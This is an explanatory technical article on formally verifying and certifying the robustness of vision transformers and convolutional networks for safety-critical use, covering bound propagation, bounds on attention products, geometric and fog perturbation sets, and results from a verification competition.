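# Formal verification and robustness certification of transformer models for safety-critical use

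## What verification meant for convolutional networks, and what attention changes

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has a given property for every input in a specified set. For image classifiers, the property is usually robustness: small changes to an image must not change its predicted class. Researchers developed verification methods on fairly simple networks, including the convolutional networks that still dominated computer vision in 2020. Many vision systems now use transformers, which were first developed for machine translation, and the older methods must be modified to work on them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews transformers in medicine, robotics, driving and other high-stakes fields, and concludes that their success has outpaced our ability to explain or guarantee their behavior.

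### Why a failed attack is not enough

Engineers usually test a classifier by attacking it. They start from a correctly classified picture and search for a change to its pixels, within some limit, that changes the class. A successful search finds a definite fault, but engineers learn much less from a failed one, because it may have missed a harmful picture. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that even if each pixel may only become slightly brighter or darker, there are far too many possible images to run one by one.

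Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that large test campaigns and manual reviews took up more than half the cost of developing aircraft software, and scaled badly. In the 2010s, the DO-178C revision of the aviation software standard and its supplement DO-333 allowed proofs to be used as certification evidence. The analyser Astrée can now prove the absence of run-time errors in C programs of a few million lines, with very few false alarms. A neural network in a cockpit would be compared with roughly this level of assurance.

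Nobody can prove that a vision network recognizes runways correctly, because nobody can write down a mathematical definition of "this image shows a runway." Albarghouthi instead proposes verifying properties that people can write down, of which researchers have studied robustness the most.

### The property, and what counts as a proof

Let F(x, i) be the score that a classifier gives to class i on image x, and let y be the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

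M(x) = F(x, y) − max F(x, i), with the maximum over all i ≠ y

A positive margin means a correct answer. Let S(x) be the perturbation set, the exact set of changed inputs under consideration; a common choice is every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. The classifier has local robustness at x if

M(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S(x).

The word "local" matters. The statement concerns one image and its neighbours, and implies nothing about the next image.

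In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) express the condition as a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the set and check that it is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard even for a simple network, so the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with model size. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the true minimum is too, which proves the condition.

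A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an image in the set that the network gets wrong. Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound, but allow a tool to give up completeness for speed. The scoring at the field's annual competition reflects the same priorities. Each tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

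An incomplete verifier that works with bounds may fail to prove a true property because the bounds include outputs that the network can never produce. When a proof fails, the user therefore cannot tell whether the model is unsafe or the failure is a false alarm.

A certificate is a proof, or a guarantee with a stated error probability, that local robustness holds for one input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. A verifier certifies 600 of those, and an attack changes the model's answer on 200 of the other 300. Certified accuracy is 60%, but the share of images on which the model is both correct and robust could be as high as 70%, because 100 correctly classified images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

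### How bounds pass through a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights are fixed after training, so the layer is a linear map plus a constant. Its matrix is large and mostly zeros, and its rows repeat the same few weights. A ReLU usually follows, computing max(0, h), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A typical verifier for such a network needs little more than a rule for weighted sums and a rule for a function of one variable with a single kink.

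The simplest rules use intervals. Take a toy network with two pixels and two classes, A and B. The pixel values are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and ε is 0.1, so x₁ can lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anywhere in [0.2, 0.4]. A linear layer computes

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂.

ReLU turns these into a₁ and a₂, and the two scores are A = a₁ and B = 0.5a₁ + 2a₂. On the unchanged image A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.65, so the answer is A.

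h₁ is lowest when both pixels are at their lowest, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and highest when both are at their highest, 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. h₂ subtracts the x₂ term, so it is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and highest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the endpoints gives the ranges [1.0, 1.6] for a₁ and [0, 0.2] for a₂. Score A then lies in [1.0, 1.6] and score B in [0.5, 1.2]. Because these ranges overlap, this check cannot prove that one score is always higher.

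Yet the toy network is robust on this set. Its smallest true margin is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. The overlap arises because the lowest A requires a₁ = 1.0 and the highest B requires a₁ = 1.6, and no single image gives both. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities vary together. In a minimal example from Albarghouthi, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

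Bounding the difference A − B directly recovers some of this loss with little computation. The difference equals 0.5a₁ − 2a₂, which is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This is positive, so the property is now proved, though the bound is still well below 0.3.

A better bound comes from a relaxation of ReLU, a simpler region that encloses the function. Let the input h of a ReLU lie in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0 its output is zero; either way it is exactly linear on the range and costs no precision. Only when the range straddles zero does the verifier have to approximate. The tightest convex region is then a triangle, with these sides:

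a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

For speed, many verifiers bound each ReLU with just one line below and one above. Shi and colleagues use the upper side of the triangle as the upper line. Their lower line is y = ax, with a = 0 when |l| exceeds u and a = 1 otherwise, which keeps the gap between the lines small. A zonotope, a set described by a centre plus shared noise terms, encloses the same kink in a parallelogram whose long sides have slope u/(u − l). One new noise term accounts for the parallelogram's height.

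In the toy network only h₂ straddles zero, and its upper line is a₂ ≤ (h₂ + 0.4)/3. Putting this into the margin, and then replacing h₁ and h₂ by their formulas in the pixels, gives

A − B ≥ 0.333x₁ + 1.833x₂ − 0.267.

The right-hand side is smallest, at 0.233, when both pixels are at their lowest. Substituting backwards to the pixels keeps most of the relations that intervals discard, which raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.233. A complete verifier would close the remaining gap by treating h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0 as separate cases, each exactly linear. One such neuron produces two cases and a thousand can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that need splitting.

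For larger networks, the verifier repeats this procedure, known as bound propagation, at each layer. Albarghouthi reports that by 2021, approximate methods of this kind had handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers, while exact constraint solving had handled networks with up to around a hundred thousand ReLUs.

### The parts of a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed that a transformer with almost no changes for images could match or beat the best convolutional networks, given enough training data. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which makes N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches. A trained linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, which is 768 in the smallest of their three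 models. The model puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a trained position embedding to every vector to mark its place. These steps are all linear, so bounds on the pixels pass through them as easily as through a convolution.

The vectors, now called tokens, then go through a stack of identical layers. Each layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward:

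z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z
z″ = FeedForward(LN(z′)) + z′

The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and shift. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, using two linear maps with a GELU between them. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It also takes a single variable, so a verifier can enclose it between two lines as before.

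Attention is the block in which tokens exchange information. In the formulation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, three trained linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, they give

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. Read from the inside out, the formula goes like this. The model multiplies the query of token i with the key of token j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides the sum by √d, because sums over long vectors grow large and push the softmax into regions where training stalls. The result is the attention score of i for j. Softmax then takes the exponential of each of token i's scores and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The output for token i is the average of all the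 value vectors under those weights.

Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel in each layer, and a linear map merges their results. After the last layer, the model normalises the class token and computes the class scores from it. The smallest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 86 million parameters, and the largest has 632 million parameters. For a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the smallest model computes about 5.6 million attention scores, each a sum of 64 products.

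### What breaks

A trained convolutional layer multiplies pixels by fixed weights, but attention computes its weights from the same image, so changing a pixel also changes the weights. This causes most of the difficulty in verifying attention.

Shi and colleagues, who built the first robustness verifier for transformers, named three difficulties. The simplest is that a self-attention layer does not have the structure earlier verifiers assumed, in which linear maps alternate with functions applied to one number at a time. The existing propagation rules therefore do not apply to it.

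Another difficulty, cross-nonlinearity, arises because attention multiplies and divides quantities that are both uncertain. The attention score, for example, multiplies an uncertain query by an uncertain key. Interval arithmetic bounds a product by computing all four combinations of endpoints and keeping the smallest and largest results, but these bounds are loose here because the query and key depend on the same pixels. If both equaled some x in [−1, 1], their product x² could never be negative, yet interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of −1. A tighter enclosure needs planes instead of lines, since a product has two inputs.

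Softmax is another such place, and it couples all the tokens. Each token's weight depends on every token's score, because the denominator sums the exponentials of all the scores. That sum includes the numerator, so bounding the two separately gives loose results. With two tokens whose scores both range over [0, 1], each true weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73, but dividing the numerator's interval by the denominator's gives 0.18 to 1.36, which includes weights above one. A convolutional classifier often ends in a softmax too, but the verifier can ignore it there because softmax preserves the order of the scores, which is all the verifier needs to check the margin. In a transformer, softmax is in the middle of every layer, so the verifier has to bound it. The weighted average then multiplies two uncertain quantities again, the weights and the values.

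The remaining difficulty that Shi and colleagues identify is cross-position dependency. A single attention layer links every pair of positions, whereas a convolution with a small kernel links only neighbouring ones, and Vaswani and colleagues note that linking every pair takes a stack of such layers. When a verifier substitutes backwards through attention, each token's bound involves every other token, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sequence length. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on deliberately small text classifiers. Pure backward substitution took about 140 seconds on Yelp reviews, while a scheme that avoids the quadratic growth by carrying bounds forwards through the attention layers took 24 to 26 seconds and produced bounds that were almost as tight.

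Layer normalisation adds another problem that is not specific to attention. It divides by a standard deviation, and when many entries may lie on either side of the mean, the lower bound on that standard deviation falls close to zero and the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large. For a one-layer Yelp classifier with standard layer normalisation, Shi and colleagues could certify a radius of 0.008 in Euclidean distance around a single word. Removing the division increased the radius to 0.384, while accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.5%.

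These losses multiply with depth. Shi and colleagues also ran plain interval bounds on Yelp classifiers of one, two and three layers, with the division already removed, and recorded the certified radius for the most sensitive word, averaged over ten sentences. It was 0.00014 with one layer, 0.00000014 with two and 0.00000000043 with three. The nearest real word that flipped the answer stayed at a distance of 0.7 to 0.8 at every depth, so nearly all of the shrinkage came from looser bounds. Tighter methods have since improved on these figures, but Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage and single out the products inside attention as the challenge that classic networks did not pose.

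## What a certificate covers: choosing the perturbation set

The examples so far used small balls around an input, where every number may move a little, whatever its neighbours do. This is convenient for a verifier, but few changes on a real road look like that. Take a photograph of a stop sign, 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network keeps its answer for ε = 1/255, so every number may rise or fall by one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. Then someone puts a sticker on the sign, a lorry knocks the post slightly askew, and fog comes in. The certificate is still true, but it covers none of these changes. Each needs its own perturbation set:

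| Change | Set that contains it | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every pixel | Norm ball | 12,288 |
| Sticker, 12 by 12 pixels | Contiguous patch | 432, at each of 2,809 positions |
| Sign leans sideways | Rotation | 1 |
| Sign tips back, or the camera moves | Homography | up to 6 |
| Thin, even fog | Blend with grey | 1 |
| Weather with no simple formula | Output of a generative model | a few |

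### Pixel balls and stickers

A norm ball contains every image within a fixed distance of x, as measured by the norm. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number, while the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At ε = 1/255, the ℓ∞ ball around the stop sign holds roughly 3¹²²⁸⁸ different 8-bit images, a number with more than 5,800 digits, and all of them would look the same to a person. A Euclidean ball needs a radius of 0.43 to enclose that set, but it then also includes images in which one number changes by 0.43 and the others stay the same.

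Unlike faint noise, a sticker leaves most pixels unchanged and may change the rest completely. If its position is known, the patch set lets each of the 432 numbers under it take any value from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance between the resulting image and the original can be almost 21, about fifty times the radius above. If the position is unknown, there are 53 × 53 = 2,809 positions to check. Bound propagation works poorly on patch sets because most relaxations become very loose when inputs can vary over their full range. Certified defences against patches therefore usually mask parts of the image and compare the resulting predictions.

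Attention lets a sticker influence the whole image from the first attention layer. In a convolutional network with 3 by 3 kernels, the first layer spreads the influence of a 12-pixel sticker to a block of 14 by 14 positions. A vision transformer with 8-pixel patches cuts the photograph into 64 tokens, and the sticker touches between four and nine of them. In the first attention layer, all 64 tokens can take in information from those few. If the covered tokens score highly against every query, they reduce the attention weight on the rest of the image. Whether a printed sticker can do this depends on the trained weights, so the architecture alone does not determine whether transformers are more vulnerable to stickers than convolutional networks. The division into tokens also helps the defender, who can drop the covered ones.

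### Rotation and scaling

A pixel ball would have to be much larger to cover the lean. Rotating the photograph by 1° about its centre moves a point 32 pixels from the centre by 0.56 pixels. At a sharp black-to-white edge perpendicular to that movement, this can change a pixel's value by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 142 of the 255 steps. The original certificate therefore covers a rotation of only about 0.007° at such an edge.

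Raising ε to 0.56 does not work, because the pixel ball then contains many meaningless images as well as the rotated ones. For example, a ball of radius 0.5 or more around any image contains the plain grey image in which every pixel value is 0.5. A network cannot be robust on such balls around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, because it would have to classify the grey image as both.

The alternative is to describe the set by the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, do this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, with aircraft runway detection as the intended use. To find a pixel's value after a rotation by θ, their method turns its position back by θ and averages the four nearest original pixels, weighted by closeness. For scaling by a factor λ it divides the coordinates by λ instead. As θ varies, each pixel's value traces a curve,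 and the verifier needs two straight lines that enclose it:

aθ + b ≤ pixel(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′.

The tool Super-DeepG first samples a few angles and finds the best line below the sampled values. This line may still cross the curve between samples, so the tool computes a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change, and divides the range of angles into small pieces. If the gap changes by at most 0.6 per degree and each piece is 0.01° wide, the gap anywhere in a piece is at most 0.003 smaller than at its midpoint. Subtracting 0.003 from the smallest midpoint gap gives a guaranteed minimum gap, and shifting the line by this minimum makes the bound sound. The upper line works the same way.

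These lines become an extra first layer of the network, with θ as its only input. Every pixel value now depends on the same θ, so the verifier keeps much of the information about how the values change together.

Cohen and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each dataset. On handwritten digits (MNIST) rotated by up to 30° in either direction, they certified every image the network classified correctly, 98% of the total, in 0.4 seconds per image. The older DeepG, which runs on a CPU and solves a separate optimization problem for each pixel, needed 211 seconds for the same result. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, rotated by up to 10°, they certified 65% against a clean accuracy of 74%. For a small range of scalings, they certified 75% against a clean accuracy of 79%. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, they certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, using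 a network with no special training for rotation.

Much of the success comes from cutting the range of angles into pieces and certifying each one. The digit result rose from 86% with 6° pieces to 98% with 1° pieces. Cutting was not enough for FGV, a rival tool that bounds each sine, cosine and maximum separately and keeps only intervals. It got no higher than 23% on the CIFAR-10 network, even with the 20° range cut into ten million pieces.

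These rotations turn the whole picture, including the background. They reasonably represent a leaning sign if the picture is cropped tightly around it, but in a wide street scene they represent a camera that has rolled.

### A moving camera

If the sign tips backwards, its top edge is farther away and looks shorter. No rotation, scaling or shear can produce this, because all of them keep parallel lines parallel. The right description is a homography, the map between two camera views of the same flat surface. It sends a pixel at (u₀, v₀) to

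u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)
v = (h₂₁u₀ + h₂₂v₀ + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃).

The shared denominator accounts for depth. When it is constant, only the simpler transformations remain.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive the nine coefficients from the camera's motion:

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K holds the focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its translation, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance. The set then has at most six free parameters, three for rotation and three for translation. The method assumes that the surface is flat, the lens is known, and nothing comes between the camera and the sign as the viewpoint changes. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, n and d drop out of the formula, and the surface need not be flat.

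The rest resembles the rotation method, except that each bound has two line segments instead of one. The proof also has to rule out division by zero, which for sideways turns happens only at angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges tested.

The certified rates are low. For turns of up to 5° in one direction, Durand and colleagues certified 61% of MNIST digits under roll, 25% under yaw (turning sideways) and 5% under pitch (tilting up or down). On CIFAR-10, the rates were 69%, 7% and 10%. Roll has the highest rates, probably because it is a plain rotation in the image, which is common in training. For yaw on MNIST, the rate fell quickly as the turns got larger, from 76% at 1° to 41% at 4° and zero at 10°.

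On German road signs, they certified no image under any of six motions (three turns of up to 5° and three shifts of up to a metre). The 178 timeouts on that dataset left some cases undecided, but these networks are also fragile under plain pixel changes. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, no tool proved any of the 45 road-sign instances, and the best tool found counterexamples for 36. So it is already generous to assume that a road-sign network could have the certificate at ε = 1/255 that opened this section.

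Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. It had no robustness training. They certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°. Both movements are very small for an aircraft on approach.

Results look better on MetaRoom, another camera-motion benchmark, but its motions are only of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 93 of its 100 instances and refuted six. The benchmark also converts each motion, which is described by one number, into separate lower and upper limits for 5,376 pixel values, which loses the information that a single movement drives them all.

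Both geometric methods compute their pixel bounds independently of the network, so a transformer verifier could use them too. Super-DeepG is already part of a bound-propagation library that accepts transformers. Neither group reports a result for a transformer.

### Fog, and images from a generator

A crude model of thin, even fog mixes every pixel with the same grey g:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tg, with t between 0 and some limit.

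This is linear in t, so a zonotope with a single noise term represents it exactly. With g = 0.7, a colour value of zero, such as the green in a pure red, rises by 0.7t. The ε = 1/255 certificate therefore covers fog only up to t = 0.0056, about half a per cent. A certificate over t itself could cover larger values, but only for fog that follows this formula. Real fog thickens with distance and blurs edges, so the proof would not apply to it. Durand and colleagues place snow and lens flare in the same category, as effects that geometry cannot describe.

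When no usable formula describes the change to an image, one can train a generative model to produce the changed images and attach this generator to the front of the network. The generator turns a short list of numbers z into an image g(z), and the perturbation set is every g(z) with z in a chosen box. The verifier treats the generator and network as one larger network whose only input is z.

Two of the competition's benchmarks work this way. The cGAN benchmark uses a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator trained against a second network, the discriminator. The generator takes a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead. The discriminator estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires that estimate to stay close to the requested distance. Ladner and colleagues report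 that the two best tools each settled 20 of 21 instances, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

LinearizeNN concerns an image-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A generator draws the camera's view from these inputs, and the controller responds to that image. The property requires the response to stay within a stated margin of a linear formula. Eight tools solved all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. A ninth, SobolBox, gave the same answers, but it relies on sampling, so its 59 positive answers are not proofs.

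These results are weaker evidence about transformers than they look. The cGAN set includes both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but Ladner and colleagues do not state which instances use which, so we can't tell how many of the 20 are transformer results. Their summary table also lists a vision transformer under LinearizeNN, probably by mistake. The benchmark's description mentions none, and the tool Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, solved all 60 instances.

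The high scores are due more to the small number of inputs. A verifier can cut a box of inputs into smaller boxes and bound each separately, and the bounds generally tighten as the boxes shrink. Cutting each of four inputs into eight parts gives a manageable 4,096 boxes, but cutting each of the stop sign image's 12,288 values in half gives 2¹²²⁸⁸, which is too many to check. The same argument applies to attention, because its products and softmax also vary less over a smaller box.

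In the competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses standard bound propagation without splitting, proved only 14 of the 59 true LinearizeNN properties. Network size matters less than one might expect. On another benchmark, whose networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters (many of them zero), four sound verifiers settled all 32 instances.

Even sampling does well with so few inputs, which is a reason for caution. SobolBox answered all 21 cGAN instances, but the organizers penalized two of its answers.

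With a small input, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway with reflections, the certificate does not cover wet taxiways, even if the box for z is labelled "weather." Someone has to compare the generator's images with real ones to show separately that it covers the operational design domain, and that evidence is statistical.

Separate certificates for two perturbations do not cover their combination. A model proven robust to every small rotation and to every level of fog could still misclassify a rotated sign in fog. To rule this out, the verifier would need a set in which both parameters vary together. Cohen and colleagues note that combinations of geometric transformations fit their framework, but each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces.

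### When the network must find the sign

So far, the network has only classified signs already cropped from the image. A car must first find the sign in a street scene, and a single margin cannot express the property once detection is included.

The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a shrunken version of the YOLOv2 object detector. It takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and divides it into a 13 by 13 grid, with five candidate boxes per cell. That makes 845 boxes, each with 25 output numbers for its position, confidence and class scores. One way to write the property is:

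for every x′ in S(x), some box b has the original object's class and a confidence above a threshold.

Different boxes may meet the requirement for different perturbed images. A verifier can simplify the proof by showing that one particular box meets it for all of them, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tool proved 66 of 72 instances, and no tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple proved eight, so the task is not trivial. But the property is modest because, as described, it does not limit how far the box may drift or forbid extra boxes around objects that do not exist. It also applies to the raw outputs, before the usual step that merges overlapping boxes. A driver-assistance system would need both of the missing guarantees, and they would have to hold after merging. The detector is also a small convolutional network. Cohen and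 colleagues name object detection as the next step for their runway work.

### One photograph or all of them

Every certificate above is local, meaning it covers only perturbations of one input, so the next frame from the same camera needs its own. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often such proofs succeed, but it doesn't provide a certificate for a new image captured while a car is driving.

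Global robustness would remove that limit by covering all inputs at once. In its simplest form it is impossible. Change a stop sign gradually into a speed-limit sign, and at some point the answer must switch, so two almost identical images get different answers. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore bring in the network's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of its chosen class. An earlier definition required every confident answer to survive any small change. They found that even sensible networks can fail this, and propose a weaker condition:

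if x and x′ differ by at most ε, and the network is confident on both, it gives both the same class.

A confident answer may now change to a different, low-confidence one. That suits a system that refers low-confidence cases to a person, but it is less reassuring in a car that has to brake.

The proof is harder because it compares two runs of the network, each starting almost anywhere in the input space. Bounding the runs separately gives huge ranges that overlap, so Athavale and colleagues track a third zonotope for the difference between the runs. In a linear layer the constants cancel, since (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′), and a small difference stays fairly small. The previous verifier for this kind of property handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. Theirs handles a layer of 500, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. The stop sign image is still far larger, with 12,288 inputs,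 and the method covers only ReLU networks.

Attention would make the comparison harder still. For a query q and key k in one run, and q′ and k′ in the other, the scores differ by

q·k − q′·k′ = (q − q′)·k + q′·(k − k′).

Small differences in the queries and keys do not guarantee a small change in the attention score, because each difference is multiplied by a full query or key vector. In a global proof, those vectors can come from any input the network might receive.

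## Bounding the products of queries and keys

The verifier must propagate the chosen perturbation set through the network, and in a transformer it soon reaches the multiplication of queries by keys, both of which depend on the perturbed input. A convolutional ReLU network has no such multiplication. Its nonlinear step is the ReLU, which is exactly linear on each side of zero, so the verifier can split the ReLU's input range there and treat each part as linear.

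The product of two uncertain numbers q and k is not linear on any range. It curves upwards, as x² does, when q and k rise together, and downwards when one rises while the other falls. For a function that curves only one way, the easiest bound is a tangent plane, because it stays on one side of the surface. The surface of the product is a saddle, so a tangent plane cuts through it and cannot serve as a bound.

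### Four planes around a saddle

Let q lie in [a, A] and k in [b, B]. Neither q − a nor B − k can be negative, so their product can't be either:

(q − a)(B − k) ≥ 0, and therefore q·k ≤ Bq + ak − aB.

The right-hand side is a plane that lies above the saddle everywhere in the box. The other pairings of endpoints give one more plane above and two below:

| Plane | Formula | For q in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 2] |
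|---|---|---|
| Above, exact at the lowest q | Bq + ak − aB | 2q + k − 2 |
| Above, exact at the highest q | bq + Ak − Ab | −q + 3k + 3 |
| Below, exact at the lowest q | bq + ak − ab | −q + k + 1 |
| Below, exact at the highest q | Bq + Ak − AB | 2q + 3k − 6 |

At q = 3 and k = −1, the product is −3. The upper plane −q + 3k + 3 is exact there, while 2q + k − 2 gives 3. At q = 1 and k = 2, the product is 2. There, 2q + k − 2 is exact and −q + 3k + 3 gives 8, so neither upper plane is always tighter. Each of the four planes is exact at three corners of the box. Its error at the fourth is 6, the width of the q range times the width of the k range. The average error over the box is a quarter of that, 1.5.

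If q and k could vary freely, the planes would be no improvement on interval arithmetic, which gives [−3, 6] for this box. They help because q and k depend on the same pixels. Suppose one change t, between −1 and 1, drives both:

q = 2 + t and k = 0.5 − 1.5t.

The ranges are the same as before, but the product now never exceeds 2.04. Substituting q and k into 2q + k − 2 gives 2.5 + 0.5t, which is at most 3, and substituting them into −q + 3k + 3 gives 2.5 − 5.5t, which can reach 8. If the network then adds 5t to the product, the first bound becomes 2.5 + 5.5t, which can reach 8, and the second becomes 2.5 − 0.5t, which is at most 3. The better plane therefore depends on what later layers do with the product, so a verifier can't choose it from the product alone.

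### One fixed plane, two directions of travel

Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier fixes the choice in advance, using one plane above and one below each product, chosen to minimize the volume between plane and saddle. They prove that the gap is always smallest at a corner of the box, so four inequalities are enough to check that a plane is valid. Solving these leaves two candidates on each side, which leave equal volume. They use the planes that are exact at the lowest q, which in the example are 2q + k − 2 above and −q + k + 1 below. Computing the planes by formula takes constant time per product. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for such planes by gradient descent, which would be slow in a model that consists largely of attention.

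The verifier already has linear bounds on each query and key in terms of the perturbed inputs. It substitutes them into the planes, taking the opposite bound wherever a coefficient is negative, and adds up the results to bound the attention score. It uses the same planes twice more in each layer, for the division inside softmax, which Shi and colleagues rewrite as multiplication by a reciprocal, and for the weighted average of the values.

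Linear bounds can be propagated through a network in two directions, and the direction can affect how tight they are. A forward pass stores a lower and an upper linear bound on every number, in terms of the inputs, and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Backward substitution, as in the earlier toy network, works from the output towards the input. For example, let x lie in [−1, 1] and let a = ReLU(x). The next layer copies a into u and v, and the one after computes u − v, which is always zero. A forward pass stores only that u and v each lie between x and (x + 1)/2, so its upper bound on u − v is (x + 1)/2 − x, which reaches 1. Backward substitution rewrites u − v as a − a, and the terms cancel before the ReLU is relaxed, which gives the exact bound of 0.

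Backward substitution is slow through attention, as the earlier timings show, so Shi and colleagues propagate bounds forwards inside attention and backwards everywhere else. A purely forward pass took 12 seconds on Yelp, about half as long as this mixed scheme, but certified a Euclidean radius of 0.576, compared with 0.866 for the mixed scheme.

Shi and colleagues measured the mixed scheme's saving on text with one changed word, and it may not carry over to images. The forward lines need coefficients only for the perturbed tokens, so they are short when one or two words change. A pixel ball perturbs every patch, so each token's lines need coefficients for all the patches, and the quadratic growth returns. A sticker that covers only a few patches is closer to the text case.

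### Noise terms instead of planes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, replaced the planes with zonotopes. Their tool, DeepT, writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Linear layers act exactly on this form. Multiplying two such numbers gives

(c + Σ gᵢeᵢ)(c′ + Σ hᵢeᵢ) = cc′ + Σ (c hᵢ + c′gᵢ) eᵢ + Σ Σ gᵢhⱼ eᵢeⱼ.

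Here c and c′ are the centres, g and h the coefficients, and e the noise terms. The constant and the single sum are already affine in the noise terms. Only the double sum, which contains products of noise terms, needs an enclosure, and one new noise term replaces it.

In the running example, t is itself a noise term, and the product is 1 − 2.5t − 1.5t². A quick enclosure uses only the fact that t² lies between −1 and 1, which gives a range of [−3, 5]. A more careful one uses the fact that a square is never negative and gives [−3, 3.5]. The true range is [−3, 2.04]. DeepT offers both kinds of enclosure. Its fast variant bounds the double sum using norms of the coefficients. Its precise variant goes through the pairs of noise terms and treats squares separately, which requires computation that grows with the square of the number of terms.

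An ordinary zonotope also fits a Euclidean ball badly. It must enclose the ball in a box, whose corners in 256 dimensions are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The "multi-norm" zonotope of Bonaert and colleagues avoids this by limiting the joint Euclidean length of a group of noise terms. The largest deviation of a weighted sum of those terms is then the Euclidean length of its coefficients, rather than the sum of their absolute values as with a box. For four coefficients of 0.5, that is 1 instead of 2.

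Noise terms accumulate. Each relaxation, as Albarghouthi notes of activation functions, can add new ones, and a vision transformer computes millions of attention scores. DeepT therefore prunes them from time to time. It ranks the terms by the total size of their coefficients, keeps a set number of the largest, and merges the rest into one fresh, independent term per value. Take

x = 3 + 2e₁ + 0.2e₂ − 0.1e₃ and y = 1 + e₁ + 0.3e₂ + 0.1e₃.

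Keeping only e₁ gives x = 3 + 2e₁ + 0.3e₄ and y = 1 + e₁ + 0.4e₅. The range of each is unchanged, but the small terms are no longer linked, so the range of x − y grows from [0.7, 3.3] to [0.3, 3.7]. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for robust training, uses the same kind of conversion, called decorrelation, and gives the same reason, that zonotopes require much more computation than boxes.

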